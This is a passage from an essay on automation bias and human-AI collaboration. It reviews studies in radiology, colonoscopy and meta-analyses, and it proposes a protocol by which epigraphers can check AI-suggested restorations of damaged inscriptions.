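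The calculation treats a missed error and a needless rejection as equally bad. If a missed error is nine times as bad, a checker who expects 10% of suggestions to be wrong should use a cutoff of 1.0 and would catch 84% of the wrong ones. That weighting could easily be justified for a wrong name in a police report, but not for a stray comma.

Searchers may also stop looking too soon. Someone who finds nothing in photograph after photograph learns to spend less time on each, and then misses faint sites that take longer to see. Asking that person to be less strict about what counts as a site will not help much if they never looked at the right part of the photograph.

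AI can change how common targets are among the images that specialists check. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that if AI sorts mammograms into groups with more or fewer cancers, radiologists may change their threshold without realising it. The archaeologists at Nazca kept only one in 36 of the model's suggestions. Real figures were rare among those suggestions, which is another reason to think that the archaeologists discarded some real ones.

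### Does expertise protect people?

Experience usually helps, but how much it helps varies a lot. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones, but they still got over half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion wrong.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found much stronger protection. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) in scans where the AI sometimes marked one that wasn't there. The table shows how often they rated scans with these false marks as unremarkable.

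| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, wrong AI estimates nearly halved diagnostic accuracy on cancers among radiology residents early in their training. More advanced residents, who had completed a breast imaging rotation, did about as well with wrong estimates as with right ones.

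With only 30 ratings in a group, a moderate effect on the very experienced readers could have gone unnoticed. The tasks also differ. Some of the false aneurysm marks were on unusual but harmless arteries, which an expert can recognise in the scan, while choosing a BI-RADS category may leave more room for doubt. Expertise probably protects people best when it lets them see for themselves that the advice is wrong.

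If so, expertise should help an epigrapher a lot in checking a restoration about bedding in an inscription about street paving, but much less in choosing between "alliance" and "assembly". It should also help a palaeographer more in checking a transcription against a clear page than in judging a suggested date for an undated scroll.

### Loss of skill

People who use AI regularly may also become worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by comparing doctors' unaided work before and after four centres in Poland introduced AI to help them spot growths in the bowel.

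According to Sánchez, the study covers 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. In the three months before AI became routine, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

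It is harder to show that AI caused the decline. In the later months, the patients may have been different or the clinics busier. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that once the centres had introduced AI, they randomly chose which colonoscopies would use it. This prevented doctors from saving AI for certain patients, but it did not make later patients comparable with earlier ones. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for recorded differences, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones. A group of similar centres that had not adopted AI would have shown whether detection fell there too.

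Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor who is used to seeing suspicious spots marked on the screen might look less carefully when the marks are missing. That would be just as bad for the patient but much easier to reverse.

A Norwegian trial found no decline in how often doctors detected a polyp of at least 5 mm. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI.

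| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before getting it.

Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other colonoscopies during the later period, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any effect may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from AI, and people who barely rely on a tool are unlikely to lose skill by using it. The Norwegian count also left out the smallest polyps, where a decline might have been easier to see.

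Historians who use AI might lose some of the skill they need to check it. A palaeographer who mostly corrects machine transcriptions gets less practice at reading difficult handwriting from scratch, and might later miss errors they would once have caught. The colonoscopy studies are weak evidence that this will happen, but they make it worth measuring. A project could do that by having its staff transcribe a few pages without AI every year.

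### What carries over to historians

None of these experiments tested historians or archaeologists. The trials of Ithaca and Aeneas did, but they left *d* unknown, and it would be a mistake to use the 20% or 34% from medicine as its value.

Historians very probably share the tendency to accept wrong AI advice, at least to some degree, because it appears in groups as different as radiologists, other physicians and online workers. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues cites further evidence from aviation. Sánchez cautions that most of the medical evidence of harm comes from single or limited studies, which leaves the size of the effect very uncertain.

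Sánchez also suggests that AI helps clinicians most when they can easily inspect what it has flagged, and least when checking an answer takes about as much reasoning as finding it. This explanation of the medical results has not yet been tested. If it is right, historians should gain more from AI when they can check a transcription against a page than when they have to judge a restoration of lost text.

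The result about CORA's sources is the most direct warning for historians, because Aeneas supplies parallels much as CORA supplied citations. The physicians wrongly treated a source that fitted CORA's answer as enough reason to drop their own. In the same way, a real parallel for a wrong restoration may persuade a historian to give up a correct reading.

Historians have the advantage of more time. An editor can spend a week on one line, whereas the physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and the online workers usually spent less than a minute per table. Among the online workers, those who took longer caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Extra time is most useful if it produces new evidence, such as another parallel or a better photograph.

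Historians can also leave a question open, whereas a patient needs a diagnosis and the participants in these experiments had to give an answer. If an editor likes a suggestion for a six-letter gap in a decree but cannot defend it, the editor can leave the gap blank.

Historians also argue in public, and other scholars can challenge a published restoration decades later, as they did with the date of the Egesta decree. Sceptics therefore have many more chances to question a wrong suggestion than they would in a clinic. But most inscriptions attract far less attention than that decree, and the three-bar sigma rule lasted a long time even though its consequences mattered to many historians.

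The main disadvantage for historians and archaeologists is that they get less feedback. A radiologist may learn within weeks from a biopsy that a suspicious mark was harmless, or within a few years that a missed cancer has grown. An epigrapher may never find out whether a restoration was right. Sterling Dow discovered his mistake only because other fragments of the stone turned up. Without such corrections, a specialist can accept wrong suggestions for a whole career and become more confident in them.

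This also makes it risky to assume that experience will protect historians as well as it protected the readers of brain scans. Those readers had probably seen many cases in which later tests settled the diagnosis, while epigraphers learn mostly from what other epigraphers have accepted.

An experiment on historians would not be hard to run. Researchers could hide a surviving word in each of 30 inscriptions and show epigraphers a suggestion for every gap. Three of the 30 suggestions would be wrong words that fit the space and the grammar. At the pace of the students in the Ithaca trial, this would take each person a little over an hour. Twenty epigraphers would together see 60 wrong suggestions, enough to estimate *d* to within about 13 percentage points if the errors were independent. The estimate would be rough, but it would come from specialists doing the relevant task.

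## Which ways of combining people and AI improve decisions

In most experiments that include wrong advice, the AI gives an answer and a person accepts or changes it. People usually decide better this way than alone, but worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Changing the order of the work, what the AI shows or who reads what can help, but each change has a drawback.

### What the average experiment found

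*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In October 2026, the same researchers published a second analysis, limited to generative AI, in *AutoAnalysis*.

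| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect sizes behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.23 puts the average combined result at about the 41st percentile of results from the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. The loss is modest, but it means that one of them could usually have done better alone.

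AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks the loss from −0.35 to −0.20. Still, the two analyses both find a loss and share almost no studies, so the loss is unlikely to be specific to older AI systems.

The average in the 2024 analysis combines two opposite results. Combinations gained 0.46 over the better partner when that was the person and lost 0.54 when it was the AI. In one set of experiments that the analysis cites, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

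Combinations of people and AI also did better on open-ended tasks than on tasks that involved choosing from fixed options, although the gain on open-ended tasks (+0.19) could be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, results were better when people and AI did different parts of the work. This is only a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### When a pair can beat both partners

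*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out mathematically the conditions under which people and AI complement each other. The person and the AI must each correct enough of the other's errors, which is possible only if they make different ones.

Suppose a person answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and the AI answers 80 correctly, and their errors are independent:

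| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 14 |
| Person wrong | 24 | 6 |

If the person keeps every answer on which the two agree, the result depends on how the person settles the 38 disagreements. Always siding with the AI gets 24 of them right, for a total of 80. To beat the AI, the person has to pick the right side in at least 25 of the 38, or 66%. Picking at random would get 19 right, for a total of 75, which is better than the person alone and worse than the AI alone. In the average experiment, people working with AI also score between the two.

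If the person also makes every mistake the AI makes, no way of choosing between their answers can bring the total above 80. This is a real possibility in epigraphy, because historians and models learn from the same printed editions.

A very accurate AI can make decisions worse. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found that people corrected fewer of the AI's errors when it had a strong advantage over them, a pattern they call a "dominance trap".

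### Why the Ithaca result is different

The two students restored hidden text more accurately with Ithaca (72%) than Ithaca did alone (62%) or the students did alone (25%). Because Ithaca alone was far better than the students alone, the 2024 analysis would predict that the combination would do worse than Ithaca alone.

I think Ithaca's list of 20 suggestions is the main reason. In a typical decision experiment, the person sees one suggestion and has to come up with any alternative unaided. The students could pick the right word from further down the list, even if they would not have thought of it themselves. A trial could test this by showing some historians only the first suggestion.

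The students may also have used knowledge that Ithaca lacks. Assael and colleagues point out that it cannot use historical and material context to make choices. Restoration is also closer to an open-ended task than to a yes-or-no decision, though each hidden passage has only one right answer.

Part of the lead over Ithaca alone could be due to chance, since only two students took part. One success also does not contradict the meta-analysis, whose results vary so much that many combinations must have beaten both the people alone and the AI alone.

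### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an AI's suggestion first tend to look for reasons it might be right. If they commit to their own answer beforehand, they have to examine the evidence, and any disagreement with the AI then shows them where to look again. Psychologists call steps like this *cognitive forcing*.

In the best-known experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021, *To Trust or to Think*) showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI suggested answers and was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer on their own, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The table shows how often workers found the right ingredient.

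| | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| One of the three forcing designs | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of workers who overcame a wrong suggestion, but workers subject to forcing still did much worse than workers without AI. The 27% pools all three designs, which did not differ significantly, so it does not measure deciding first specifically.

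Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the averages, forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. On those figures, forcing improves accuracy only if more than about a fifth of the suggestions are wrong. That threshold is rough, but it suggests that forcing is better suited to difficult restorations than to good transcriptions of clear pages.

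Another drawback of forcing is that workers tended to like and trust a design less the better it protected them from wrong suggestions. People who enjoy mental effort also gained more from forcing, so it may do the least for the people most likely to be careless.

Later tests have had mixed results. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 70 American physicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either from the start or after answering on their own. Those who consulted it from the start scored 85%, while those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. The difference between the final scores could easily be due to chance. The AI alone scored 87%, so there were relatively few bad suggestions for an independent first answer to guard against.

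*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The dermatology physicians who used CORA also answered first, but their final answers were still wrong on two-thirds of the questions that CORA got wrong.

A first answer can also influence the AI. The physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the system was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. Everett and colleagues found that, in a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% for lists the AI had made without seeing any physician's answer. A historian who tells a chatbot "I think this is *symmachia*" and then asks for its view may therefore get agreement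 that is only weak evidence for that reading.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps a person see when the AI is wrong only if it makes the answer easier to verify. A description of how the AI reached its answer usually does not make verification easier. When a program highlights a route through a maze, anyone can check that it reaches the exit by following it. But if a program highlights the words that led it to call a hotel review fake, the reader still has to decide whether the review is fake.

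Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a closely related idea with mazes. They reasoned that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the effort of solving the problem themselves, and may accept the answer without checking it if checking saves no effort. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone.

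By this standard, parallels explain a restoration better than saliency maps do, but they are not always quick to check. Confirming that the crucial word survives on the stone may mean finding the edition, reading the editor's notes and looking at a photograph. If that takes 20 minutes for each of ten parallels, a busy historian may count the parallels instead of checking them.

People do not always check AI suggestions, even when checking is easy. In the meal experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised. When the AI was wrong, it had missed the main source of carbohydrate, so workers could have found the error by comparing the list with the photograph. About half the workers without AI identified that ingredient, but only 8% of those who saw the explanation immediately did.

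A helpful-looking diagram can lead even experts to trust a wrong answer from a language model. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which this sometimes happened to people experienced with knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts.

Lee and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their own small study, in which five students asked a chatbot about food and health. Tables beside the chat showed the facts it had retrieved. In one example, the chatbot was asked why spinach is good for gout. The table showed that it had correctly looked up gout, but it had never looked up spinach, and a user could discover this only by noticing that the table had no row for spinach.

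The redesigned system shows the evidence before the answer. Six food researchers who tried it examined the evidence first and traced some errors to their source, but the study did not measure whether they caught more errors than they would have with an ordinary chatbot. The study also found that users could not check for information that was missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge. This limit applies directly to parallels, because a historian who has never met a rival formula will not notice that it is absent from a list of parallels that all support the model's choice.

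In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference on average to how well people and AI performed together. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that the effect of explanations may depend on feedback. When people saw explanations but never learned the correct answers, the combination scored 0.31 below the better of the person or the AI alone. When they received both, it scored 0.30 above, though the uncertainty range for this gain includes zero.

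Feedback may teach people which kinds of explanation accompany wrong answers. But none of the studies randomly varied feedback, and only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition with it. Historians get hardly any feedback on real restorations, so they most resemble the group that did worst.

### Stated uncertainty and abstention

An AI's confidence scores can also help people decide which of its answers to check. This works only if the scores are higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong. A common measure of this is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 for useless scores and 1 for perfect ones.

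*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested simulated AI advisers that were all right 66% of the time but differed in AUC. Each 0.1 increase in AUC was associated with a gain of about two percentage points in combined accuracy, relative to the better partner. With a higher AUC, people were also more likely to beat both their own first answers and the AI. This may help explain why showing confidence made no significant difference on average in the 2024 meta-analysis, since a confidence score with a poor AUC does little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

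The AI can go further and withhold its least certain answers. Suppose it is right on 75 of 100 gaps, and 12 of its 30 least confident answers are right:

| | Right | Wrong | No suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers every gap | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| AI withholds the 30 least confident answers | 63 | 7 | 30 |

The share of suggestions that are correct rises from 75% to 90%. But the historian loses 12 correct suggestions, and would have to restore at least 12 of the 30 gaps whose suggestions were withheld, unaided, to get as many right answers as before. This loss matters if the editor cares more about printing more text than about printing fewer mistakes.

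Withholding some advice may also keep experts attentive to the rest. According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts who received advice on every question gradually paid less attention to it. Experts whose AI had sometimes abstained had about 2.6 times the odds of accepting later advice that would have corrected their wrong answers, though this estimate has a wide margin of error. Non-experts showed no such effect.

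People also need to be able to abstain, and AI advice seems to discourage them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happened even when the advice was wrong. Offering money for accuracy made people somewhat more willing to withhold judgement, but still less willing than they were without AI. An editor who would have left a gap blank may therefore feel able to fill it once AI suggests a plausible word, even though the suggestion may be no new reason to believe the word is correct.

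### Independent second readers

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, 2026) tests the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, so the AI's answer cannot sway that person. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. This method beat the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises one person, in all ten datasets that Berger examined, including ones on medical diagnosis and misinformation, apparently because people are not good enough at telling right advice from wrong.

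In the earlier example with 100 questions, the second reader would see the 38 disagreements. A reader who got 70% of those right would bring the total to about 83, compared with 80 for the AI alone. This would take 38 extra readings. But disagreements tend to be hard cases, and a second reader who got only 60% right would bring the total to 79, slightly below the AI alone. Either way, the second reader would not see the six cases that both the first reader and the AI got wrong.

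The largest trial of a related design is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the standard group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, an AI system scored each examination for risk. One radiologist read each examination, and a second read only those with the highest risk score. These radiologists could also see the AI's scores and its marks on suspicious areas, so the AI sorted the work and advised them but was not an independent reader.

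Veronica Hernström and colleagues published the results on detection and workload in 2025. In 2026, Jessie Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* the results on *interval cancers*, cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
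| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In the trial, radiologists working with AI did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Interval cancers fell by 12%, but this could be chance, because the uncertainty range runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial met its aim of showing that the AI group did not do appreciably worse.

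Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were found afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. The extra cancers also raise the 80.5% figure, because they count as successes whether or not finding them early helped anyone.

MASAI could measure these things because follow-up reveals many of the cases that every reader got wrong. If the AI and the radiologist both miss a dangerous tumour, it will usually grow until a doctor finds it, and the cancer registry will record it. A wrong restoration of an inscription has no such later effect, so a mistake that an epigrapher and a model share will usually go unnoticed. A trial of second readers in epigraphy could count how often they disagreed on real gaps, but it would need gaps with known answers to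 show who was right.

### A protocol for restoring a gap

The following protocol is a proposal based on this evidence, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It extends the order used in Google DeepMind's Aeneas trial by always showing the parallels before the predictions. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) propose a similar sequence for accountants, also untested. They warn that people can anchor on their own mistaken first estimate, and that compulsory checks can become a formality.

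Suppose an epigrapher has 100 damaged decrees, each with a gap to restore. A colleague adds 100 similar texts and hides a surviving passage in each, matching the real gaps in length and position. The model must not have trained on these texts, and the epigrapher should not know them well. Everyone works from typed transcriptions at first, because a photograph would show which letters are really lost. For each text:

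1. The epigrapher records a reading, or chooses to leave the gap blank, and says how confident they are. The model never receives this answer.
2. The epigrapher sees parallels, without any proposed restoration. They check whether the key words survive on the stone, search for rival wordings and record a second answer.
3. The model shows its ranked proposals with its confidence in each, or shows nothing if its confidence is too low. The epigrapher records a final answer and a reason for any change. Leaving the gap blank is still an option.
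4. If the epigrapher's first reading differs from the model's first choice, a second epigrapher restores the gap without seeing either.

For the decree with the six-letter gap, the epigrapher might write "assembly" at step 1, then find three intact parallels for "alliance" at step 2 and change the answer. The record would then show that the change came from evidence other historians can look up. If the epigrapher changed the answer only at step 3, after seeing "alliance" at the top of the list, an editor would have good reason to ask for a better argument before printing the new answer.

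The hidden passages show how well the checking works. Suppose the model's first choice is wrong for 25 of the 100, and the epigrapher's final answers are as follows:

| Final answer | Model's first choice right (75) | Model's first choice wrong (25) |
|---|---|---|
| Right wording | 66 | 8 |
| Left blank | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong wording | 4 | 12 |

These invented results show why blanks need their own row. The epigrapher corrected 32% of the wrong suggestions, but avoided a wrong restoration in 52% of those cases by either correcting the suggestion or leaving the gap blank. Of the 90 gaps the epigrapher filled, 16 (18%) were wrong. Copying the model's first choice every time would have given 75 right answers instead of 74, but also 25 wrong ones instead of 16. Peh and colleagues call the score from passing on the AI's output unchanged the "AI floor", and a project should always report it beside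 the historian's score.

The 52% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points because it is based on only 25 wrong suggestions. Four epigraphers working on different texts would halve that margin. At the pace of the students in the Ithaca trial, step 1 alone would take each epigrapher eight hours for 200 texts, and the later steps could easily take longer. A project could save time by using the protocol on a sample of its gaps and reserving step 4 for restorations that a historical argument depends on.

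The colleague should reveal the hidden passages only when the whole batch is finished, and then go through the mistakes with the epigrapher. This gives historians some of the feedback their work normally lacks. The next batch should contain new texts and new wrong suggestions, to test whether the epigrapher has learned to catch more of them.

The project can also use the records from each step to decide what to change. If epigraphers abandon correct readings mainly after seeing parallels, the search may be returning too many texts that favour one wording. If they do so mainly after seeing the proposals, the project could list the proposals in random order, or show them only for gaps the epigrapher had left blank.
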